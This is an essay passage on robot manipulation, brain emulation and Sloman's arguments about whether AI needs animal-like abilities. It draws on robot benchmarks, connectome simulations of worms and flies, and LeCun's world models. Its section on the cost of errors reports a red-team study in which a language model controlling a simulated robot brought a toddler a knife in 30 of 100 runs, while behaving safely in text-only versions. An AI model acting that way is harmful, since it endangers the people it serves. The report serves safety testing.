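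When the robot in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) works alone, the model receives images from up to four cameras, including some from the last few seconds, and produces the next 50 movement commands, which cover one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands, which takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, and then switches to new ones based on more recent images. A second network can draw what the scene should look like a few seconds later, which gives the model a more exact goal than words such as "open the fridge door".

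Some demonstrations are clumsy, and a network that copies all of them may learn a mixture of good and bad methods. Ai and colleagues therefore label recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, its instruction always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. Adding poorer recordings to the training made the model better at folding laundry when they were labelled this way, but could make it worse without the labels.

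π0.7 turns lists of numbers into lists of numbers, as Schmidhuber's formula does, and it can fold a shirt, which keeps changing shape. The format Sloman complained about is therefore less of an obstacle than he thought. But π0.7 learns mainly by imitation, so its success does not show that a robot could learn the same things just by maximising a reward.

Since the autumn of 2026, general-purpose language models have become serious competitors in robot control, although their developers did not build them for it. The models look at camera images and write commands or code for the robot. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes a demonstration in which an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The result was very good after five iterations. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless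 Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Argon model taught a humanoid robot to play cornhole, a beanbag-throwing game. These demonstrations do not establish how often the models succeed at such tasks.

### Success rates in new places

Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. In 14 scenarios, the robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row, for example to tidy things away or clean up a spill. π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models.

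In a stricter test, the model had to fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms. The company had collected its folding demonstrations mostly on smaller, lighter arms and had none from the large ones. The model succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, with an average of 375 hours of practice at controlling robots, tried the same task by remote control. They had never folded shirts with these arms either, and they succeeded 80.6% of the time. (They had to work through the robot's grippers, so this does not compare the robot with people folding shirts by hand.)

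The model also changed its method. Operators of the small arms often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table. With the large arms, the model gripped the shirt from straight above, which suited those arms better. This is some evidence of competence, since the model did not just repeat the movements it had seen.

Longer unfamiliar tasks, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, were too hard for the robot alone, so a person coached it with instructions like "open the air fryer". The company then trained a planning model on the coach's instructions, and the robot did about as well without the coach.

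Ai and colleagues also admit that they can't be sure which tasks are really new to a model with so much varied training data.

These are the company's own tests. In an outside evaluation, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised every task five times, keeping only the notes and code it had written, and then had ten attempts at each task in new rooms with different lighting and layouts. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

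| | Setting | What was new | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7, familiar tasks | Real robots | Varied | Often over 90% |
| π0.7, unfamiliar tasks or robots | Real robots | The task, or the robot for that task | 60–80% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, ten tasks | Simulation | Rooms and task details | 61 of 100 |
| All models, loading a dishwasher | Simulation | Rooms and task details | 5 dishes in 90 attempts |
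| All models, loading a washing machine | Simulation | Rooms and task details | No items loaded |

The laundry result depends partly on the robot and its training. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot from the company Galbot won a household contest among 16 teams without remote control. *全自主参赛拿下三项金牌，具身智能从赛场测试迈向真实场景应用* (张, 2026) reports that it picked up clutter, folded clothes, did the washing and opened a door. When a parcel arrived, the robot stopped to fetch it and then went back to work. According to the article, most teams chose remote control, although this halved their scores. The article is promotional, so it's weaker evidence than an independent test with published success rates.

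Robots are weaker at long sequences of actions. BEHAVIOR is a benchmark of 1,000 simulated everyday activities, and its 2025 challenge used 50 long household tasks. The winners, Ilia Larchenko, Gleb Zarin and Akash Karnatak, scored 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks.

Progress has since been fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks in five benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. It rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in the three months to November 2026. General-purpose language models now rank first and second. But robots are still slow, and most of the tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

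### Reading the picture and planning the work

To build the crane, a robot has to see what it can do with each part. Sloman, Wyatt and colleagues (2006) illustrated this in *Long Term Requirements for Cognitive Robotics* with a blurry photograph of a cup and saucer. People looking at it can see where a finger and thumb could grip the cup, and how they would have to turn their hand at each point around the rim. The researchers knew of no computer vision system that could do this. They argued that a robot could not learn it by storing links between sensations and movements, because there are far too many possible surfaces and angles. It would need to represent the shapes themselves, independently of its own sensors and motors.

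The shirt experiment weakens this argument a little. π0.7 learned from sensations and movements, yet found a suitable grip for different arms. It might have done so by developing the kind of representation that Sloman and colleagues thought necessary, but the experiment does not show whether it did.

RoboColiseum tests robot control in simulation, and one of its tasks is to lift a pot with two arms. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a language model recognised the pot but gripped it awkwardly. After a hint to hold the handles, it lifted the pot without trouble. The model could identify the pot and move the arms, but it had missed the affordance, which is that the handles can be used for lifting. A robot with the same weakness might recognise a Meccano strip but pick it up in a way that covers the holes.

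It's unclear whether a robot could work out the crane's structure from one picture. GPT-6 Astra can design a three-dimensional model of a car's transmission, so it can represent how a large number of parts fit together. Its painting of the bridge is weaker evidence, because painting only requires copying what is visible, while building the crane also requires inferring how the hidden back is held together.

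Finding the parts is easier. *GroundingPI* (2026) presents a model that marks exactly where a named object is, even when the object is tiny or the scene is cluttered. It averaged 73.7% over 34 tests, compared with 71.5% for a GPT-6 model, according to a summary by Le Fil Robotique (2026). A robot that makes mistakes at this rate could still find most Meccano parts, since it can move things around and look again.

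Choosing an order is probably the easiest part for a language model. In RoboColiseum, language models did better than specialised robot-control models at following instructions and understanding spatial relations. They did worse than the best specialised model at general handling, such as pouring or opening doors. They also needed a record of what they had already done. With it, GPT-6 Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts, but without it, in only two. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed movement.

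### Lining up holes and turning nuts

Meccano bolts are about four millimetres thick and fit their holes with only a few tenths of a millimetre to spare. π0.7 resizes each camera image to 448 by 448 dots. If the image shows a table 90 centimetres wide, each dot covers

900 mm / 448 = 2 mm

so the model can't see from this view whether two holes line up. Cameras on the robot's wrists give a closer view, but the gripper or the strip may hide the hole.

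A person can move the bolt around until it drops in, and can feel whether the nut has caught the thread or is going on crooked. π0.7 receives images and joint positions but no touch data. If a joint stops short of its target, something is probably in the way, but this gives little information about whether a nut is slipping between the fingers.

Robots can already do some precise work. In Artificial Analysis' simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a cart in all ten attempts. Its true success rate could still be well below 100%, because a robot that succeeds 74% of the time has a 5% chance of ten successes in a row (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). The task did not include turning a nut.

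In a contest using real robots, 48 teams worked on industrial tasks such as turning metal parts the right way round and sorting parcels. Only one team got full marks in a task on site, according to 智东西's *ICRA真机挑战赛唯一满分，一支中国具身新团队浮出水面* (2026). Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, but over the next three months the leading system's odds on Playground's index rose 21-fold. Robots may therefore soon align holes routinely, but they have yet to show they can reliably start a small nut without seeing it.

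### Brooks on touch, and the reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has long argued that people underestimate how hard it is to use a hand. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* (2018), he pointed out that he could take his car keys out of his pocket without looking, but would not let a robot near that pocket. In 1977 he programmed a robot arm with two parallel fingers that slid together and apart, and forty years later his company was selling a gripper with the same basic design.

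In a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks criticised companies that hope to train humanoid robots on videos of people at work. A video shows how a hand moves but not what the hand feels, and the human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Brooks describes an experiment by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson's group in which a person took about four times as long to pick up and light a match after their fingertips were numbed. Brooks thinks a network can't learn a skill from data that leaves out the sensations the skill depends on.

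Several companies are betting that he is wrong about how much video can teach. Runway's *Praxis-1* presents a model that uses what it learned from video to control real robots. In the first stage of training *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026), the DeepCybo team took all the physical examples from videos of people handling things, but it then trained the model further on human demonstrations, robot recordings and simulations. The model's published scores measure how well it understands scenes, and the only evidence that it can produce movements is a set of selected examples.

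Robots can already do a lot without a sense of touch. Robots running the π0.7 model can peel vegetables, make espresso and fold laundry using cameras and joint positions. The model was trained on both robot demonstrations and human video.

One of Brooks's own examples also supports this reply. In 2018 he wrote that a person with a reach grabber, a stick with two plastic fingers, is more dexterous than any robot hand in history. The grabber has no sense of touch at its tips, so the lack of touch sensors can't be the only reason robots are clumsy. The person still feels weight and resistance through the handle, though, and would have great trouble using the grabber to start a nut on a bolt.

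### Noticing mistakes

A robot that builds a crane has many opportunities to fail. Suppose it has to fit 40 bolts and gets each one right 95% of the time. If every failure is final and independent of the others, the chance of finishing the crane is

0.95^40 = 0.13

or 13%. At 99% per bolt it would be 67%. Now suppose that the robot gets each bolt right only 95% of the time, but notices every failure and can try once more. The chance of success per bolt becomes 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975, and the chance of finishing the crane is

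0.9975^40 = 0.90

or 90%. Noticing and repairing mistakes therefore helps more than reducing the error rate from 5% to 1%, as long as a failed attempt does not damage anything.

Robots can use feedback to correct themselves to some extent. When the RoboColiseum testers stopped telling GPT-6 Astra how far the robot's movements had differed from the intended ones, its success rate at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%. The average number of decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and the time rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes.

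People still do much of the work of diagnosing robots' failures. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) mentions typical problems at companies that use its models, such as an inside-out garment, an ingredient that would not stay in a scoop and a part that landed in the wrong position. Developers look at such failures and decide what to demonstrate next. In one example, a robot smooths the edges of spacers for its own assembly, a task its developers had worked on for four days. The method works, but it falls far short of Sloman's example of a child who sees that a ladder has loose rungs, refuses to climb it and suggests glue.

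### Legs have advanced faster than hands

In every attempt in Artificial Analysis' simulation, every language model got the robot to walk to its goal without disturbing a package. The task mostly tests finding a way through a room. At the games in Beijing, real humanoids ran 100-metre sprints and competed in the long jump. *横扫最难赛场，复核满分，银河通用无遥操出战100%夺冠* (齐, 2026) mentions new records as well as motors that caught fire.

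Robots have quickly become better at walking, partly because they can practise in simulation. In 2021, Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once on a single graphics chip. The robots learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about 20, and the resulting program also worked on a real robot. Engineers usually vary the simulated robot's weight and the ground's friction during training, so that the program still works when the real values differ.

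A simulation of a robot's fingers has to be more exact than one of its feet. A foot usually presses on the ground with the robot's whole weight, whereas a small nut touches the fingers and the bolt in several places, and a tiny difference in friction determines whether the nut turns or slips.

The gap between robots and animals is therefore uneven. Moravec's explanation of his paradox suggests that walking should be harder to engineer than tool use, because legs are far older than hands that use tools. Some kinds of legged movement do remain difficult, as the robot Salto's unreliable landings show.

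### Data, hardware, cost and the price of errors

Robots may lag behind for reasons other than the difficulty of the thinking involved, such as a shortage of data. Language models learn from text already on the internet, while somebody usually has to produce robot demonstrations one at a time. The organisers of the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge supplied about 1,200 hours of demonstrations. A toddler who is awake for 11 hours a day gets that much experience in less than four months.

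Some robots may therefore be clumsy only because they lack experience. If they are still clumsy after training on several times as much good data as a child gets while growing up, the problem will look more like poor data efficiency, which is part of what Sloman thought AI researchers had failed to explain.

Hardware is another possible reason, since all the robot arms in the π0.7 experiments had simple two-fingered grippers. Researchers could test how much the hardware matters by asking expert operators to build the crane by remote control, using the same arms and cameras as the model. If the operators succeeded and the model failed, the hardware would not explain the failure. The operators and the model did about equally well with the shirts, so the arms may have limited both.

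Robots controlled by large language models are also expensive to run. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a test by the data company Toloka with a real two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at selecting objects 90% of the time, compared with 30% for a conventional control program, but each attempt cost about $5.

Investors are nevertheless willing to fund development. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion. Physical Intelligence says real-world applications "are not easy", and that construction, surgery and warehouse work each require an entire company.

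Mistakes in the physical world can cause damage and take time to undo, even during practice. A language model can try thousands of mathematics problems at once, and a wrong answer breaks nothing. A single robot needs almost seven days without a break to make 10,000 one-minute attempts, and someone has to put everything back after each one.

A robot's mistake in a home can also hurt somebody. Bhamidipaty and colleagues had language models control a simulated robot in situations designed to expose failures. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, but the Claude models they tested almost always behaved safely when they only read about such situations. These rates do not apply to ordinary use, but a much lower rate would still be a good reason to keep a robot out of homes, even if it folded laundry well.

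## Whether a computer could in principle do what an animal brain does

Sloman raised the possibility that animal brains do something digital computers cannot, though he did not claim to have proved it. Robots may be clumsy because they lack practice or good hands, but if he was right, more data and better hands would not be enough to match what animals can do.

Whether a computer could do what an animal brain does can mean three separate things: whether it could produce the same behaviour, whether it could do so by the same mechanism, and whether it could have the same experience. A machine's ability to build a nest, for example, does not depend on whether it feels anything.

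*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it only matches what a brain does, and an emulation if it also works by the same internal causes. Many people use "simulation" for both. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would have the memory, or report that there was none.

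### The case that it could

The usual argument is that a brain is a physical system and a computer can simulate its parts accurately enough, so a computer with the right senses and body could do whatever the brain does.

Many people support the second step with the physical Church-Turing thesis. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. The thesis is that no physical device can compute anything that a Turing machine could not compute with enough time and tape. Nobody has proved this claim about physics, but the argument needs only the weaker claim that a Turing machine could compute everything in the brain that matters for behaviour.

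An obvious worry is that brains change smoothly and computers work in steps. A simple model of a nerve cell shows how much this matters. The cell's voltage v starts at −52 millivolts, and the cell fires when v reaches −45. If a steady input pushes the voltage up by g, then

20 ms × dv/dt = −52 − v + g

where dv/dt is how fast the voltage changes. With g at 10 millivolts, v rises towards −42, quickly at first and then more slowly, and the exact solution is that the cell fires after 24.08 milliseconds. A computer can approximate this by assuming that the voltage changes at a constant rate during each short step.

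| Length of each step | When the simulated cell fires |
|---|---|
| 5 ms | 25 ms |
| 1 ms | 24 ms |
| 0.1 ms | 24.1 ms |
| Exact solution | 24.08 ms |

A real nerve cell that receives the same input twice usually doesn't fire at exactly the same moment, so a precise enough simulation would have errors smaller than the brain's own variation. Small errors can still grow, as they do in weather forecasts, and the simulation may eventually behave differently from the particular animal, but it only has to do something that the animal could have done.

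The thesis does not guarantee that the calculation will be fast. A Turing machine might need a million years to work out one second of a squirrel's thinking. Speed is no longer a problem for small animals' nervous systems when the model cells are very simple. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a single graphics chip can simulate such a system at the size of an insect's. If the chemistry inside each cell turns out to matter, the calculation could take enormously longer.

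### Sloman's doubt

If a string runs through a ring that is held still, you can pull the string out by either end, but pulling both ends at once will not get it out twice as fast. People see that this cannot work. A learner that relied on past cases could get it wrong, because two people pulling usually move a thing faster than one.

Sloman (2018), in *Can Digital Computers Support Ancient Mathematical Consciousness?*, uses this example to argue that "necessity and impossibility are not types of probability". As with the toy on a slack string, measuring any number of triangles cannot show that the angles must add up to 180 degrees. He concludes that neural networks trained on statistics cannot even express the idea that something is impossible.

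In another of Sloman's examples, corner A of a triangle ABC moves away from the side BC, along a line that passes between B and C. Sloman asked at least 40 people, most of them not mathematicians, what happens to the angle at A. All of them worked out that it gets smaller, though many could not say why it has to. They did not need to know the size of the triangle or use a formula.

Sloman believed that this ability developed from one that many animals have. An animal that can tell an action can't work doesn't waste time trying it. He thought weaver birds must have something like this, because there are far too many possible arrangements of leaves for a bird to learn by trial which ones hold together, or for evolution to supply a reflex for each.

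However, a few general rules might cover a great many arrangements. Sloman also accepted that the birds may not know what they are doing or why it works, and remarked that the same is true of electronic calculators. If so, the birds are not evidence of anything a computer could not do. His doubt depends mainly on people's ability to recognise that something must be true.

### What a trained network can express

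A network that learns from statistics can compute exact rules as well as probabilities. For example, a unit might add two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and switch on if the total is above 1.5. Training on examples might have set that threshold, but once it is fixed, the unit switches on exactly when both inputs are 1.

This unit follows an exact rule without representing that the rule is exact. A language model can do more, because it can use the word "impossible" in an argument. Sloman asks, for instance, whether a triangle and a circle can have exactly seven boundary points in common. They cannot, because a straight side meets a circle at two points at most and a triangle has three sides, so the maximum is six. A language model can write out this argument. It chooses each word by probability, but those are probabilities of what to write next, not of whether a triangle with seven such points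 exists.

The model might only be repeating an argument from its training text, so new theorems are better evidence. In 2026 AI systems proved important new theorems, and some of the proofs were in a form that a separate program can check line by line, accepting a step only if the rules of logic allow it. Together, a trained network and a checker can discover that something must be true and show why.

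Sloman knew that computers could find proofs. He mentions a geometry program that in 1964 found a proof its developer had not known, and he exempts systems based on logic from his complaint about statistics. But trained networks now find proofs too, so his division between systems that learn and systems that can establish necessity no longer holds.

He could still reply that these proofs start from axioms (statements accepted without proof) and rules that people wrote down. The Greeks had to discover the axioms of geometry, more than two thousand years before David Hilbert put them into modern logical form in 1899. They also found that a ruler with two marks can divide any angle into three equal parts, which is impossible by the methods Euclid allowed. They cannot have derived this from Euclid's axioms alone, so they must have had some other way of reasoning about space, which the AI proofs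 do not explain.

### Would spatial insight need a different machine?

Sloman thought a computer might be able to do what an animal brain does, though he saw limits in the Turing machine's tape. The symbols on the tape have no parts, and nothing on it can stretch or rotate. He suggested replacing the tape with something like a membrane, on which a reasoner could make marks, deform them and compare the result with the original. In his talk *Why current AI and neuroscience fail to replicate or explain ancient forms* (2019), he added that the brain may compute with chemistry, which mixes continuous and discrete changes.

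However, ordinary symbols can express a fact about continuous movement. Suppose corner A of the triangle moves to A′, along a line that crosses BC at D. If you extend one side of a triangle, the outside angle is larger than either opposite inside angle. So angle BAD is larger than angle BA′D, and angle CAD is larger than angle CA′D. Adding these inequalities shows that the angle at A was larger than the angle at A′. The proof uses no measurements, covers every triangle and every distance, and takes up a few lines in a computer's memory.

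Even a real membrane, which is continuous, would not be enough for this. Stretching it once shows what happens to one triangle, but the reasoner must still recognise that the size and shape make no difference. Sloman admits that it is unclear what to add to the membrane to make this possible.

Computers can also handle a mix of continuous and discrete change. In the model nerve cell above, the voltage rises smoothly and the cell then either fires or does not. Sloman suspected that Alan Turing was thinking about non-digital reasoning when he wrote his 1952 paper on how chemicals form patterns in living things. But Turing described the chemicals with equations and used the Manchester University computer to work out an example.

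*We should only expect to find the Computational Mind beyond the scope* makes a related objection, that a Turing machine receives a fixed input and then works alone, whereas minds constantly interact with the world. The textbook machine does work this way, but a robot's computer takes in new camera images while it runs.

To show that computers can't do what brains do, someone would have to find a task that people or animals can perform and no program could. No program can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it follows from the usual axioms, but nobody has shown that people can do this either. Sloman's examples show that we don't know how people see that some things must be true, but not that a computer could never do it. He presents the idea as a research project rather than a conclusion.

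### The worm: a wiring diagram since 1986

A very small brain is the obvious place to start testing whether a computer can reproduce what a brain does. The roundworm *C. elegans* is a millimetre long and has only 302 nerve cells. John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, after 15 years of work, but forty years later no computer model can do everything the worm does.

The best-known attempt, OpenWorm, began in 2011. Its simulated worm can crawl, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that it does not yet learn or find its way by smell or temperature, as real worms do. In the version they describe, signals go from the nerve cells to the body but not back. A newer model, BAAIWorm (2024), includes the senses and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement.

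A wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but not how strongly they affect each other. Researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's cells, and OpenWorm fills some gaps with values from other species. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated single cells and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often did not follow the wiring, because cells also release chemicals that reach other cells without a direct connection.

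Most of these measurements were impossible until recently. Scientists first used light to switch the worm's nerve cells on and off in 2005, and nobody has yet recorded more than about half of those cells at once. The slow progress is therefore weak evidence that a computer can't do what the worm does, and better evidence that knowing the wiring is only a small part of knowing how a brain works.

### The fly: reflexes but no walk

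In October 2024, the FlyWire project published a map of the wiring of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 nerve cells. Researchers have since mapped the brain together with the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings, in one female and one male.

In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built about the simplest working model possible from the wiring of a fly's brain. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that they gave every cell the same properties and set the strength of each connection by the number of contacts between the cells. They adjusted only one number for the whole brain. When they stimulated the cells that taste sugar in the model, the cells that extend the fly's mouthparts became active, as in a real fly.

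*Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking* (Pugliese, Chou and colleagues, 2026) shows that simulations can also help to discover mechanisms. Its simulations of the fly's nerve cord led to a circuit of only three cells that can produce the rhythm of a walking leg.

*The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) connected both complete wiring diagrams to simulated bodies. With nothing added, sugar made the fly extend its mouthparts in every run, and its legs resisted being pushed. This resistance persisted in 39 of 40 tests that replaced the leg muscles with various motors or artificial muscles. But the fly could not stand up. When it tried to walk, it moved on average 1.5 legs at a time and fell over. In the air, it tipped over within about a quarter of a second.

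To make the fly walk and fly, Muñoz Arias added controllers that engineers had written or trained. The simulated brain could signal these controllers to turn or climb. Real flies have no such controllers, so the model is missing something that coordinates the legs and steadies the wings. He suggests that the number of contacts may be a poor measure of a connection's strength, that the electrical connections and brain chemicals left out of the model may matter, or that the simulated body may be too different from a fly's.

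### A fly that found its food

A month earlier, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) had reported a more impressive result in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They ran the female fly's wiring in a simulated body without training it. The simulated fly walked around obstacles and reached 95% of odor sources. When they shuffled the connections but kept the number of connections each cell had, it reached 18%.

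But the researchers wrote by hand the rule that compared the smell on the left and right and turned the fly. The simulated brain supplied a single number, called the valence, which determined whether the fly turned towards the smell or away from it, and how strongly. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not show that the wiring computes the turn.

Muñoz Arias rebuilt the experiment to see how much this mattered. His version did less well with the original wiring, but the pattern was similar. He then fixed the valence at 1, whatever the simulated brain was doing:

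| Average number of sources reached, out of 32 | Original wiring | Shuffled wiring | Main smell-learning area disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain supplies the valence | 22.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Valence fixed at 1 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.8 |

With the number fixed, a fly with scrambled wiring found food as well as one with the original wiring. When he switched off the turning rule instead, the fly did no better than one that wandered at random.

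Minnick and colleagues also taught their fly to avoid a smell. While it searched for food, a simulated dopamine signal weakened certain connections. Every fly reached the source before training, and none of 20 did afterwards. At first the signal had almost the same effect when there was no smell, so the flies had not really learned about the smell. The effect became specific to the smell only after the researchers cut the strength of one group of connections to 15% of its original value, to bring activity in the smell-learning area closer to that of a real fly.

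A realistic walk is not evidence that a model works like the animal, because training can produce one even from the wrong animal's wiring. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, to the body of a fly. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, and the fly walked very realistically. As they intended, we can learn nothing from the result about how worms or flies work.

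The same caution applies to a model from the Janelia research campus in Virginia, presented in November 2026. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) reports that the team linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the nerve cells that control it, and used machine learning to work out how the system behaves. When the simulated fly turned, some of its cells showed activity patterns similar to those in living flies, and activating these cells also made it turn. This is better evidence than a realistic walk alone because it compares cell activity as well as movement.

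### "Can" and "soon"

So far, the failures seem to result from missing information. In a real fly, for example, a large nerve cell triggers the escape jump partly through electrical connections, which the wiring diagram does not record. In Minnick and colleagues' model, the jump muscle's nerve cell did not respond until they added a connection by hand on each side. This is what one would expect if computers can reproduce brain processes once somebody knows what they are, but this repair does not show that a computer could reproduce a whole fly.

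None of this shows when a computer will do what an animal brain does. The argument that a computer could do what a worm's brain does was as good in 1986 as it is now, and the emulation of the worm is still unfinished. Part of the reason may be that few people have worked on such problems. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They also report that the cost of mapping a nerve cell fell from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for young zebrafish. At that price, mapping a mouse's roughly 70 million nerve cells would cost $7 billion, and those cells are larger and harder to trace than a young zebrafish's. The mouse map would also lack most of the information that is missing from the worm's map.

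Progress in copying brains has been slow, but machines could gain animal abilities without such copies. The trained flight controller kept Muñoz Arias's simulated fly in the air when the wiring could not, although it was not copied from a fly's brain. Engineers who only want the behaviour can use whatever works, and they may get a robot to leap between branches long before anyone can explain how a squirrel does it.

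## Whether advanced AI needs the abilities of animals and children

The third step of Sloman's argument is that human-level AI requires the abilities of animals and young children, or something equally hard to build. If so, an engineer who wants human-level AI to prove theorems can't avoid problems as hard as building a machine that leaps between branches, even if she has no use for such a machine.

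Advanced AI might need the abilities of animals and children simply because human-level AI includes the ability to do physical work. A stronger claim is that other abilities depend on these physical ones, so a machine without them could not do mathematics or science either. Brooks, Sloman and LeCun have each defended a version of this claim.

### Insects, geometers and cats

Brooks wanted to build intelligence in roughly the order in which it evolved. In a paper he wrote in 1985, he proposed controlling a robot with layers of simple behaviours. The lowest layer only keeps the robot from hitting things, so on its own it makes the robot stand still until someone approaches, then back away. The next layer makes it wander, and a third sends it towards places it has detected in the distance. A higher layer can override a lower one, but the lower layers keep working if the higher ones fail.

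In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks argued that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move, see and survive, because evolution spent most of its time on those abilities. Moravec reasoned similarly, and the observation selection effect is a problem for both arguments.

Building robots layer by layer worked well for insect-like machines. Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* (2018), credits the method with more than 20 million robots in homes. But nobody has kept adding layers until such a robot could hold a conversation, and the machines that can now converse did not start out as insect-like robots.

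The 2018 essay also contains a better argument for starting with perception. Someone who knows no Korean and tries to learn it from a dictionary that defines Korean words in Korean might guess some of the meanings from knowing how people live, but an alien who had never heard of Earth could not. Brooks thinks that a program whose symbols are connected only to other symbols is in a similar position to the alien, and that it needs some kind of perception to connect them to the world.

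Sloman argues that mathematics depends on spatial abilities that people share with crows and weaver birds. If a machine can't do mathematics without them, we should expect AI to get stuck on mathematical questions, at least those that nobody has answered before.

LeCun uses the cat as a milestone for AI. In a 2024 interview with the Wall Street Journal, he argued that a cat has a model of the physical world, a lasting memory and some ability to reason and plan, all of which he thought language models lacked. Fortune (2026) quotes him as calling language systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he considers large language models a dead end.

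### What LeCun's company has shown

LeCun left Meta in 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* describes as a Paris company that launched in January 2026. AMI Labs says on its website that it aims to build systems that understand the real world, remember, reason and plan, which is close to LeCun's description of a cat. It also says that "real intelligence does not start in language".

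The company is trying to reach that goal with world models. LeCun defines a world model as something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*).

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's most relevant result so far. The system predicts representations, as the video model V-JEPA does, but it also takes the robot's actions into account, so it can plan. Given a picture of the goal, it simulates sequences of actions and chooses the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal.

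One of the tests was a maze for a simulated four-legged "ant". Suppose that a representation contains only two numbers, the ant's position along a corridor and the angle of one leg, and that the goal is (10, 0). The system measures distance by adding the squared differences:

| | Predicted outcome | Distance, counting the leg | Distance, position only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | (9, 3) | 1 + 9 = 10 | 1 |
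| Plan B | (7, 0) | 9 + 0 = 9 | 9 |

A planner that takes the leg into account chooses plan B, although plan A brings the ant closer to its goal. Zhang and colleagues therefore use several levels, each predicting twice as far ahead per step as the one below. The leg moves too quickly to predict far in advance, so the higher levels learn to ignore it and keep the ant's position. The top level then gives the level below an intermediate goal, and this repeats down the levels until the lowest one chooses the movements.

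With one level, the ant reached its goal in 18% of attempts. Two levels raised this to 39% and three to 73%, but a fourth reduced it to 63%.

The higher levels learned to ignore details only where some things change much faster than others. They hardly did so in the block-pushing and cube-moving tasks, which are closer to what a toddler does all day. The simulations also had a fixed camera and background. With videos of real robots, the researchers tested the quality of the plans but did not carry them out on a robot.

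LeCun has also worked on this problem outside the company. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote at New York University, presents a world model small enough to train on a single graphics chip in a few hours. The model plans up to 48 times as fast as some larger ones. V-JEPA 2-AC, an earlier model that LeCun worked on at Meta, needs about 16 seconds to plan each action, and a comparable system that predicts pixels needs about four minutes (*From Generation to Simulation*, 2026). A cat hunting mice has to act faster than either system.

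In September 2026 one of the company's vice presidents said that it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). A company less than a year old can't be expected to have built an AI with the abilities of a cat. If it does build one, that would show that world models work, but not that every other approach to advanced AI will fail.

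### Sloman's other requests

Besides the toy crane, Sloman asked in 2012 for performances that people would commend in an outstanding pupil or student. He added that "Newton, Einstein, Mozart, etc." could come later. By December 2026, AI systems had met most of these requests:

| Request | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Proofs and disproofs of famous conjectures | Yes, and far exceeded |
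| Language | Fluent debate on almost any subject | Yes |
| Engineering | Software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more | Yes, for software |
| Science | Gold-medal scores on astronomy olympiad papers | Yes, for written problems |
| Music | Songs that most listeners can't tell from people's | Probably |
| Toy puzzles | About half of the BabyVision puzzles in early 2026 | Partly |
| An account of how the machine does it | Partial explanations of simple tasks | No |

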